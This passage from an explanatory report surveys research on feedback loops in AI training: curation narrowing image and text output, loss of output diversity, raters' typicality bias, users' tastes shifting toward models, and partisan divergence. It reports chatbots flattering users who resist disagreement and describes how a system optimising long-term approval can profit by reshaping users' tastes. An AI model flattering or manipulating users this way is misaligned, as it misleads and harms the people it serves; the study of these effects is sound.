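Neither source shows that a deployed model learned from user feedback to pick out vulnerable people, but there is better evidence that models respond to the cues they would need to do so. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34 percent of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14 percent from users who seemed open to it.

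Simple instructions can reduce flattery in chatbots, at least in simulation. Lee describes work by Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusions. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the number of answers that affirmed a delusion by 73.8 percent, and having them check their answers first brought the reduction to 77 percent. No patients took part, so it is unclear whether people with delusions would accept the franker answers or look for a chatbot that agreed with them.

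## How retraining on chosen outputs narrows what models produce

Users' choices can favour flattery or many other qualities, and a model that keeps retraining on the outputs people chose will produce more of whatever they favour and less of everything else. Image generators are the simplest example. Midjourney generates four pictures for each prompt, and users can ask for a larger version of their favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney's output, contains only the pictures that users enlarged.

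Researchers call this selection *curation*. A developer who trains on curated pictures doesn't need a reward model, because the data already reflects the users' taste. Ferbach and colleagues asked what happens when the cycle repeats and each generator learns from users' favourite pictures by the previous one.

### Curation as preference training

In their model, the generator draws K pictures at random and a user picks one according to the Luce choice rule. The next generator learns to reproduce the picked pictures exactly. If K is very large, the probability of producing a picture x changes from $p_t(x)$ in round t to

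$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

The denominator is the same for every picture, so each round multiplies a picture's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and then rescales. After t rounds the factor is $e^{t\,r(x)}$, the same as in the formula for preference training with β equal to 1/t.

Suppose a generator's output is half watercolours and half pencil drawings, and watercolours have a reward 0.2 higher. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a watercolour by 1.22, so watercolours make up 55 percent of the output after one round, 88 percent after 10 and 98 percent after 20. Preference training gave the same 88 and 98 percent for this gap with β at 0.1 and 0.05. Developers choose β in preference training, but a curation loop in effect lowers it every round without anyone deciding to.

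The narrowing is slower when users choose from only four pictures. At the start, one user in 16 sees four drawings and so can't pick a watercolour. With four pictures, watercolours reach 82 percent after 10 rounds and 95 percent after 20.

### Why the variance vanishes

To see why the reward rises, write w for $e^{r}$. Users pick pictures in proportion to w, so the average of w in the next round is

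$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[w] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}_t[w]} = \mathbb{E}_t[w] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(w)}{\mathbb{E}_t[w]}$$

The rise is proportional to the variance, because users can improve the mix only if some pictures are better than others. With K pictures per choice, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average rises by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(w)}{e^{r_*}}$$

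where $r_*$ is the highest reward among the pictures that the first generator could make.

The average of w can never exceed $e^{r_*}$. If the variance stayed above some fixed level, the average would rise by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually exceed that limit. The variance must therefore shrink toward zero as the average approaches its maximum. In the example with unlimited choice, the variance has fallen to 7 percent of its starting value by round 20, and further rounds barely improve the output.

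Retraining on chosen outputs necessarily removes only variation in reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop ends with the first generator's own output, restricted to the pictures with the top reward. If watercolours of boats and of mountains tie for the top reward, both survive in their original proportions. Exact ties are probably rare, though, and a reward gap of 0.01 has the same effect over 200 rounds as a gap of 0.2 has over 10.

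The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as planes and cats, with an image classifier standing in for the users. In each round the generator made 50,000 pictures, and the classifier's choices determined which 2,500 to keep. When the reward was the classifier's estimate that a picture showed a plane, planes dominated the output within ten rounds. The researchers then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

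### Mixing in reference data

A developer can limit the narrowing with *reference data*, which comes from outside the loop and stays the same every round. It might consist of ordinary photographs or of pictures from the first generator. The table shows the percentage of watercolours in the example, where the reference data is half watercolours and half drawings.

| Rounds | Unlimited choice, no reference data | Four pictures, no reference data | Unlimited choice, one tenth reference data | Unlimited choice, half reference data |
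|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 73 | 68 | 67 | 55 |
| 10 | 88 | 82 | 75 | 55 |
| 20 | 98 | 95 | 78 | 55 |

When half the training data is reference data, the share of watercolours settles near 55 percent. At that point about 60 percent of the pictures users pick are watercolours, and averaging these with the reference data gives 55 percent again. When only a tenth is reference data, the share settles near 79 percent. A developer who uses more reference data keeps more variety but gives up some reward.

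Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop with reference data still yields a higher average reward than the reference data alone. They also prove a limit on how far the generator can move away from that data, but only if curated pictures make up less than 1/K of each round's training data, where K is the number of pictures users choose from. With four pictures, the guarantee therefore requires more than three quarters reference data. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) show in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that when the share of reference data is above the same threshold, the loop settles at the same point from any start. When users choose from an unlimited number of pictures, they prove convergence for any positive share of reference data, given further technical conditions.

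Reference data also makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in taste. Without it, a reward gap of 0.001 between watercolours and drawings eventually leaves only the favoured kind. Zhao and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, a small change in the rewards changes the final mix only slightly.

When Ferbach and colleagues retrained a model on two thirds real photographs and one third curated pictures in the experiment that rewarded confidence, the ten classes stayed roughly balanced. The average reward rose and then levelled off.

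### How far real training departs from the theorem

The theorem about collapse assumes that only curated output enters the training data. Ferbach and colleagues expect datasets collected from the web to keep containing both real and curated material, so the columns with reference data are more realistic than the others. But a developer may not know the proportions, because generated pictures are hard to recognise.

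The theorem also treats all pictures as answers to the same prompt. A Midjourney user who asks for a pencil drawing chooses among four pencil drawings, so her choice doesn't make watercolours more common. Curation should therefore narrow the range of pictures for each prompt more than the range of subjects and styles that people ask for. Vague prompts such as "a house by the sea" leave the most room for narrowing.

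The theorem requires training to reproduce the chosen pictures perfectly, but real training doesn't. A finite sample can miss rare kinds of picture by chance, and the next generator then has no examples of them. Earlier researchers found that generators can deteriorate badly when they retrain on their own output without any selection, so imperfect training probably makes the narrowing worse. The theorem also assumes that everyone shares one fixed reward, which fails if the pictures change people's tastes.

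The selectors' taste determines which outputs are kept for retraining. Ferbach and colleagues point to LAION-Aesthetics, an image collection filtered by a reward model trained on ratings from a small project. The project's documentation includes a warning that its raters were mostly Western and educated.

### When the developer selects too

Companies also filter outputs themselves. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) model a loop with two selectors. The developer chooses which outputs to train the next model on. The public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share or upvote, which adds them to the data for later rounds. The long-run result depends on how much the two sides' favourite outputs overlap.

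| Favourites of developer and public | What survives |
|---|---|
| The same | The shared favourites, in their original proportions |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites they have in common |
| Entirely different | The developer's favourites, narrowed to those the public likes best |

Variety is lost faster when the public and the developer fully agree. If both prefer watercolours by 0.2 and the effects of both selections carry over, watercolours reach 88 percent in 5 rounds instead of 10. When they agree only partly, anything that only one side ranks highest disappears, however much that side likes it. For example, an odd style that the public loves disappears if the developer thinks it is only good.

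The result for when the developer and the public have entirely different favourites is less secure, because it depends on how the model treats the two selections. Falahati and colleagues assume that each new model exactly reproduces the developer's selection, so the public's choices have a weaker influence. If both selections carried over in full, their effects would multiply and it wouldn't matter who chose first. Suppose the developer gives watercolours a reward of 1, drawings 0 and collages 0.8, while the public gives them 0, 1 and 0.8. Watercolours win under the theorem, but if both selections carried over in full, collages would win because they have the highest combined reward, even though they are neither side's favourite.

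The researchers also tested the theory on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using preferences about response length. When both sides wanted four words, the model's average reached four within ten rounds. When they wanted different lengths, the average also settled at around four. The paper gives the developer's preferred range as 1 to 3 words in one place and 3 to 4 in another, so it is unclear whether this result matched the developer's preference or was a compromise.

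Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can do three things at once: keep outputs that only one side favours, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from any starting point. A developer who adds reference data in effect gives up the third, because the final mix depends on what that data contains.

Like the earlier theorem, these results assume fixed rewards and perfect training. They also assume that the original data shrinks to a negligible share of the total, which a developer can prevent by keeping the share of reference data constant. Finally, they assume the public has a single taste, which leaves out disagreement between users that could preserve variety.

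### Users who disagree and models that share data

Disagreement among users preserves variety only if different users consistently prefer different things. Take two groups that each choose watercolours over drawings 55 percent of the time. In the first, everyone has the same slight preference. In the second, 55 percent of users always pick a watercolour if they can, and 45 percent always pick a drawing if they can. The first group produces the loop described above, in which drawings disappear. In the second, the minority keeps putting drawings back into the data, so watercolours settle at 55 percent of outputs if choice is unlimited and at about 59 percent if users see four pictures at a time.

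Preference training would lose this advantage because pooled comparisons don't distinguish between the two groups. With β at 0.05, both groups would get 98 percent watercolours. Retraining on each person's picks therefore serves a divided public better than training on pooled preferences, as long as the minority keeps using the system.

Zhao and colleagues allow for disagreement by adding random variation to the reward, and the loop still converges. But their model generates new variation for every picture, so it is a better description of an unpredictable person than of one who reliably prefers drawings.

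Some users may choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick the wrong pictures on a rival's site. They find that the average reward for genuine users keeps rising if the saboteurs' choices are positively correlated with genuine preferences. If the correlation is negative, that rise is no longer guaranteed, and mixing in real data isn't enough to restore the guarantee.

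Models can also narrow by learning from one another. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) analyses networks of generators that train on each other's output as well as on their own real data. Sharing synthetic data shrinks the differences between the generators. The analysis involves no user selection, so similarity between companies' models does not by itself show that user feedback caused it.

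### How similar language models' answers are

Most measurements of language models compare finished models or successive stages of one model's training. They therefore test the effect of a single round of selection more directly than they test the predictions about many rounds.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for a detailed test. They had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety. They then converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured the similarity of each pair on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

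Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models independently described an iPhone case with phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a better baseline from pairs of the original answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20 to 32 percent of these pairs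 exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of the pairs in one of the original tests. Scores above 0.8 were therefore two to three times as common as the shared request explains, but this excess is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had an AI model label what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of the original answers and in 80.5 percent of 750 new ones from 15 more recent models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots. The similarity scores therefore show that models repeat themselves and each other, but not that they are less varied than people.

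Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but their tests of reward models suggest how preference training could contribute. They collected ratings from 25 people for each answer and found that reward models agreed less well with the average rating when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed. A reward model may therefore score one of two equally good answers higher by mistake, and training amplifies that mistake just as it does a real preference.

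### Which stage of training loses the variety

Researchers can separate the effect of preference training from other causes by measuring variety before and after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The Think version reasons step by step before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. RL-Zero goes straight to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning or preference training. The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the variety in the base model, which had only learned to predict text.

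| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Instruction tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that used it. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked answers from two other AI models. Instruct started from the instruction-tuned Think model and then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 percent of the lost variety. This left more for preference training to remove, so preference training had a large effect on Instruct and a small one on Think, and both ended up with about the same variety.

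Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in meaning. Think's stories used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but they were much more alike in meaning.

Other researchers have found that preference training matters more. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that work by Liu found that instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers to the same question all meant the same thing for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a test of common misconceptions. These findings can both be right if variety is lost wherever the training data is narrowest, as the difference between Think and Instruct suggests.

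Sometimes a specific set of examples causes the narrowing. The same paper describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the data they should match, and that fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

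None of these results measure a feedback loop driven by live users' choices. As with sycophancy, human preferences may have reached Olmo 3 indirectly, through the models whose answers it imitated. The results show that a developer who removed every human rating from training could still get a model with little variety.

### Raters' liking for typical text

Preference training can also narrow a model because raters like familiar text, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call *typicality bias* in *Verbalized Sampling*. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate both correctness and overall helpfulness. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned its wording a higher probability. Estimates of the effect from two base models were similar, at 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07.

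The bias may be partly reasonable, since predictable text is easier to read and readers may therefore find it more helpful. HelpSteer also contains many kinds of request, and surprises are less useful in a clear explanation of a tax rule than in a poem.

Zhang and colleagues show what the bias does in preference training. They write the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. Put into the formula for preference training, this gives

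$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so training amplifies the starting model's tendencies. For example, the starting model might tell one of two equally funny jokes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Training then favors the first joke only because it was more common to begin with. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, the exponent is 1.5 and the trained model tells the first joke 65 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the exponent is 6 and the trained model tells it 92 percent of the time. These values are invented, and the HelpSteer estimates don't translate directly into α because they use the average probability per token.

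If models narrow partly because they tend to give the most typical answer when asked for only one, asking for several should help. In a prompting method called verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes and the probability of each. Across poems, stories and jokes, this raised a variety score to 1.6 to 2.1 times what it was when asking for one at a time. Human raters also found the results more varied. For jokes, however, most of the gain came from asking for a list. The average variety score was 30 for single jokes, 59 for a plain list of five and 63 for a list with probabilities.

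The trained model must therefore still contain much of the variety that it rarely shows. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports this. When asked to choose at random between equally likely options, the models picked the same one in more than 94 percent of calls. For some prompts, the model's internal scores favoured one option by more than a million to one. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, does little to restore variety in such cases, because doubling it would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

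Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't restore variety on their own. But the change they tested was stopping the Think model from reasoning before it answered, so their result doesn't show that better prompts would fail. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, such as telling the model to act as a poet known for startling images. Every version increased the spread of the embeddings. The most effective versions reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so part of the apparent gain may be in how the ideas were phrased.

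### When narrowing is what users want

Much of the variety in a base model's answers consists of mistakes, and training that removes them does users no harm. Someone who asks for the sum of 17 and 25 wants 42 every time. To measure how much of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, Karouzos and colleagues compared variety among all answers with variety among correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, less than 10 percent of the loss remained once they left out wrong answers. The figure was 38 percent on another programming test, 57 to 64 percent in mathematics, and 83 percent for instructions about format, such as a word limit.

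Losing variety among correct answers can matter to a developer who has the model answer a question many times and takes the most common answer, though it may not matter to someone who needs only one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was still the better choice because its single answers were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the base model. Voting reduced accuracy on questions about common misconceptions, where the models agreed on the wrong answer.

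Varied output also makes better training data for the next model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics problems, had another model solve them, and trained a small model on the results. Training on problems written one at a time lowered the small model's average accuracy on three tests from 40.7 to 34.5 percent, while training on problems written with verbalized sampling raised it to 45.5 percent. A loop that produces narrow data can therefore make later models worse, even at tasks with one right answer.

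For open-ended tasks, the objection is weaker because the discarded answers are not necessarily worse. Olmo 3's base model wrote the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the finished Think and Instruct models wrote about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. A finished model is therefore the better choice for a person who wants one bedtime story, but not for a magazine that receives hundreds of its stories. Doshi and Hauser found the same conflict when people wrote with AI help, which improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

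When a question is contested, the lost answers may represent somebody's view. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects, Think lost 78 percent of the base model's variety. The measurement doesn't show which opinions disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues note that a model could give varied answers and still leave out a point of view, while one that seems repetitive could include the views that matter.

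### Training for variety and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to raise β, which keeps the model closer to where it started. This preserves the alternatives, but the model then misses most of what it would have learned from raters, including which answers are wrong.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that ordinary preference training can make a model always give one answer even when people are divided, which the paper calls *preference collapse*. It proposes instead that a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. If people split 55 to 45 between two answers, the model would still give the less popular one 45 percent of the time. This would be a poor target for factual questions, because if 10 percent of raters prefer a false answer, the model would give it 10 percent of the time.

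A developer can also change the penalty. The usual Kullback-Leibler penalty is only 0.69 times β if the starting model gives two answers equally often and the trained model drops one. Reversing the comparison, so that it averages over the starting model's answers, makes the penalty grow without limit as an answer disappears. Karouzos and colleagues list this among several proposed remedies, along with rules that keep a model's output from becoming too predictable and methods that favour unusual answers among the good ones. The reversed penalty also discourages the trained model from dropping the starting model's mistakes, so it suits creative writing better than arithmetic.

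Skipping instruction tuning and preference training preserves the most variety but has the clearest drawbacks. RL-Zero's versions solved 50 to 61 percent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. In creative writing, their outputs were about as varied as the base model's and no better.

Broader training data appears to require fewer resources. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to collect examples from many models with different training. Instruct's partial recovery supports this advice, although preference training then removed much of what the broader data had restored. Karouzos and colleagues also cite research by Jain and others, which found that current methods can't preserve variety only in the tasks that benefit from it.

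## How users and models change each other

The theory of curation assumes that the generator changes from round to round while its users' tastes stay the same. But people who see mostly watercolours may come to like watercolours more, and the next generator then learns from their new taste. When both the generator and its users' tastes can change, where the loop ends can depend on where it started.

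### When taste follows the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe each output x by a list of features φ(x), such as its style or subject, and users' taste in round t by a list of weights $w_t$ on those features. The reward for an output is how well the two match, $\langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$. In each round users pick among the model's outputs by the Luce choice rule, and the developer trains the next model on what they picked, with or without reference data. Taste then moves part of the way toward $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$, the average features of what the new model produces:

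$$w_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,w_t + \delta\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

If δ is 0, tastes are fixed and the earlier theorem applies.

Suppose users start out liking watercolours and drawings equally, but the first generator happens to make 60 percent watercolours. With fixed tastes and unlimited choice, the share would stay at 60 percent, because users have no reason to pick one kind over the other. If users' tastes instead move a tenth of the way toward the generator's output each round, watercolours reach 80 percent of the output after 10 rounds and more than 99 percent after 20. By then, users who see one picture of each kind pick the watercolour about two thirds of the time. If the generator had started with 60 percent drawings, drawings would have taken over the output and users would have come to prefer them.

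Wei and colleagues prove that any output can take over in this way if it starts far enough ahead and its features differ from those of every rival. When users' taste is close to an output's features, that output gets a higher reward than the others, so each round of selection shrinks the rivals' share by at least a fixed factor. The average output then looks more like the leader, which moves users' taste closer to the leader and preserves its advantage. In the example, the proof applies only once watercolours make up more than 87.5 percent of the output and taste already strongly favours them, but the calculation shows that a much smaller lead can be enough.

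### Why reference data can remove the early lead

Reference data that is half watercolours and half drawings pulls the mix back toward the middle. If users' tastes were fixed and equal, the output would eventually return to 50 percent of each even if reference data made up only a tenth of the training set. When tastes change, a tenth isn't enough, and the loop settles at 91 percent of whichever kind started ahead. When reference data makes up more than a third of the training set, the loop returns to an even split regardless of which kind started ahead.

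The loop has only one outcome if the curated share of the training data is small enough. Suppose two copies start from different mixes and tastes. The reference data is the same in both, so only the curated data can carry the difference into the next round. Selection and changing tastes can enlarge that difference, but only by a limited factor. A small enough curated share more than offsets this factor, so the copies get closer every round and end up in the same place.

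Wei and colleagues' proof uses a worst-case estimate of this factor, so it requires far more reference data than the example needs. Their formula guarantees a single outcome in the example only if curated pictures make up less than 0.3 percent of the training data. When users choose more sharply, as they do in the researchers' experiments, the limit falls below one part in ten billion. The experiments with reference data were therefore well outside the theorem's range.

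In those experiments, the users were simulated, and classifiers sorted each output into a class. The users started with a strong preference for one class.

| Output | Initial taste | Reference data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ten classes | Planes | None | Planes rose from about 10 to over 95 percent in 20 rounds |
| Small photographs, ten classes | Cats | None | Cats took over instead |
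| Small photographs, ten classes | Planes | Half | Planes levelled off at around 50 percent |
| Small photographs, ten classes | Planes or cats | Nine tenths | All classes stayed near 10 percent |
| News text, four topics | Sport | None | Sport passed 90 percent in 10 rounds |

The experiments are better evidence about selection than about changing tastes. Taste moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds the value the researchers had set still accounted for more than 80 percent of it. When they let taste move 30 percent of the way, planes took over more slowly, because users first drifted toward the generator's varied early output. Planes then became common enough to pull taste back toward them. Taste that follows the model can therefore delay a takeover as well as cause one.

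The choice of reference data also matters. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 percent of the output, although users preferred planes. When reference data made up half the training data and was drawn evenly from all ten classes, all four fell short. When it made up only a third but consisted almost entirely of pictures of those four classes, all four stayed above 8 percent. A developer who controls the reference data can decide which classes survive and, in this model, also influence what users come to like.

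### Whether people take on a model's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides the strongest experimental evidence that people change. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers said "sad" for 65 percent of new groups.

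The classifier enlarged the bias because the participants' answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels, with just enough switched to make 53 percent "sad", it reproduced the three-point bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels, 53 percent of them "sad", it classified every group as sad, because "sad" is the best guess every time if the faces give no clue to the label. The participants' answers, which were right 63 percent of the time, gave a result between these extremes.

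A new set of participants first judged groups of faces on their own and called 49.9 percent of the groups sad. In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the trials where the classifier disagreed. Their initial answers also became more biased. The share of initial answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of these trials to 61.4 percent in the last. It averaged 56.3 percent over all blocks, 0.84 standard deviations above the baseline.

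The same procedure with people in place of the classifier did not increase the bias. People who had studied other participants' answers called 54.8 percent of new groups sad, hardly more than the original group, and participants who then saw their answers did not become more biased. Believing that answers came from an AI also contributed to the effect. Participants picked up less of the classifier's bias when they thought its answers came from a person, and they picked up some bias from human answers they thought came from an AI.

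The classifier was right slightly more often than the first participants had been, so people had some reason to learn from it. Glickman and Sharot also found that an accurate AI improved people's judgement. But participants were making rapid guesses about strangers' faces, on which few people have firm views. The rise from 50.7 to 61.4 percent also happened while they were still seeing the classifier's answers, so it can't be used to judge how long the bias would last without them.

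Political opinions also seem to shift, though people hold them more firmly. University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary, a liberal-biased or a conservative-biased version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who used a biased version leaned toward its bias, even when it went against their own party. Wei and colleagues cite earlier evidence that biased writing assistants shift users' opinions on the subjects they write about.

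*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines what happens when a population learns from models that learned from it. It defines lock-in as a state in which a population holds false beliefs with entrenched confidence. In its mathematical model, lock-in results from the feedback loop and from people trusting the AI too much. For illustration, suppose everybody thinks a false claim is 60 percent likely, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A chatbot trained on their writing gives the same odds. Anyone who treats its answer as independent evidence multiplies the two odds and gets 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent. If each new chatbot learns from the now more confident population, the figure rises to 84 percent and then to 96 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim. People who knew that the chatbot was only repeating them would stay at 60 percent.

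The paper also looks for this effect in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It finds that the range of concepts shrank around the release of some new model versions, and describes this as partial support for the effect. A new version can also attract different users or kinds of task, so the timing alone doesn't show that people's ideas narrowed.

### Why a system can gain by changing its users

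In all these cases the change in people is a side effect. But changing people can also be a way for a system to maximise approval over a long period. In an invented example, a user approves of a documentary 60 percent of the time and of an angry political clip 50 percent of the time. Each clip she watches raises her chance of approving of the next one by 5 points, up to 90 percent.

| Number of visits | Expected approvals, documentaries only | Expected approvals, clips only |
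|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 16.2 |

A system that looks only at the next visit shows the user documentaries. One that looks more than five visits ahead does better by showing clips, because it can create a taste that is easier to satisfy. This complicates the usual advice to reward long-term satisfaction instead of clicks. The same thing can happen even if the company doesn't build a system that plans ahead. If it tests two versions for several months and keeps the one with higher approval, it will choose the one that changed its users.

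Whether the user has lost anything depends on which of her tastes is the standard. The system spent 20 visits showing her the worse option by her original taste, but she is now getting what she likes by her later one. If developers always used the original taste, a music service could never get credit for teaching someone to enjoy jazz. Always using the later taste would justify any manipulation that succeeded. Asking whether she would have agreed to the change in advance avoids both problems, but clicks don't show whether she would have.

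Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that when someone keeps choosing the same thing, the cause may be a lasting preference, earlier exposure or both. They also warn against treating every change in a user as harm, since people often ask for advice in order to change their minds. They recommend following users over time and specifying in advance which outcomes would be bad.

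A system that plans only a short way ahead has no incentive to change its users, but it can still change them. In Wei and colleagues' model, nobody plans ahead, yet the early lead still determines where tastes end up.

### Users who choose between models

Users can also influence a model by leaving it. If conservatives and liberals prefer different chatbots and each chatbot learns from its own users, the chatbots may become more different, which could make later users even more likely to choose by politics. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this the centrifugal alignment spiral in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. It requires that politics affects which model people choose, feedback from different audiences changes the models, and people notice the resulting differences and act on them.

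Evidence on how politics affects choice comes from a companion experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one. The researchers randomly varied whether participants saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether political or general-knowledge questions came first. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later task that paid participants for accuracy, so the payment didn't stop people from choosing along party lines.

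Participants returned to their previously preferred model 71 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The published estimates imply a return rate of about 65 percent when the models had neutral labels and 77 percent when they had brand names. Brand names therefore seem to increase loyalty somewhat, but most repeat choices didn't depend on them. Some participants may have returned to a model because it gave better answers.

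### Training twin models on partisan feedback

Törnberg and colleagues tested whether feedback from different audiences changes models by training pairs of identical models on audiences with opposite political leanings. The starting model wrote eight answers to each of 500 Pew Research Center survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had answered very differently. Simulated users then compared the answers and always chose the one most popular in their party over the least popular one. In each pair, one model learned from an audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other from an audience with those proportions reversed.

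The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also disagree, without any information about who was asking. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three open models.

| Model | Questions the two copies answered differently |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 20.6% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 12.1% |

In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. That consistency is better evidence than the percentages, because some of the disagreement could be random, and the experiment didn't include two copies trained on the same audience to measure how much.

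The effect also spread to subjects that the feedback didn't cover. When the researchers removed all questions on one of four broad subjects from training and tested the models on that subject, the Qwen copies still gave different answers to 34 to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the prompt format. For Qwen, the political direction stayed the same in every run. For Mistral, the direction carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare, and for GPT-OSS it varied.

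The experiment deliberately used strong training. With fewer passes through the data and smaller updates, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1 percent of questions and the copies of Mistral on 3.8 percent. Real audiences are also less divided than 90 to 10, and real party members disagree among themselves, which the simulated ones never did. Törnberg and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether the mechanism can work and don't estimate how far commercial models have diverged.

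### Pooling the feedback

A company can break the link between a model and its audience by training the model on feedback from everybody. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on a smaller, half-billion-parameter Qwen model by gradually replacing each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole surveyed population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions the two copies answered differently |
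|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With full pooling, both copies learned from random samples of the same population, so the last 3.8 percent probably reflects chance. The researchers ran each condition only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Their evidence that differences build up as feedback accumulates is weaker. As they raised the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 20 to 50, disagreement between the copies rose from 20.6 to 26.9 to 32.9 percent. However, the 20-user condition differed from the unpooled condition in the table only in its random seed, and disagreement in the unpooled condition was 31.9 percent instead of 26.9. Changing the seed can therefore shift the result of a single run by five points, and the increase from 20 to 50 users was only six.

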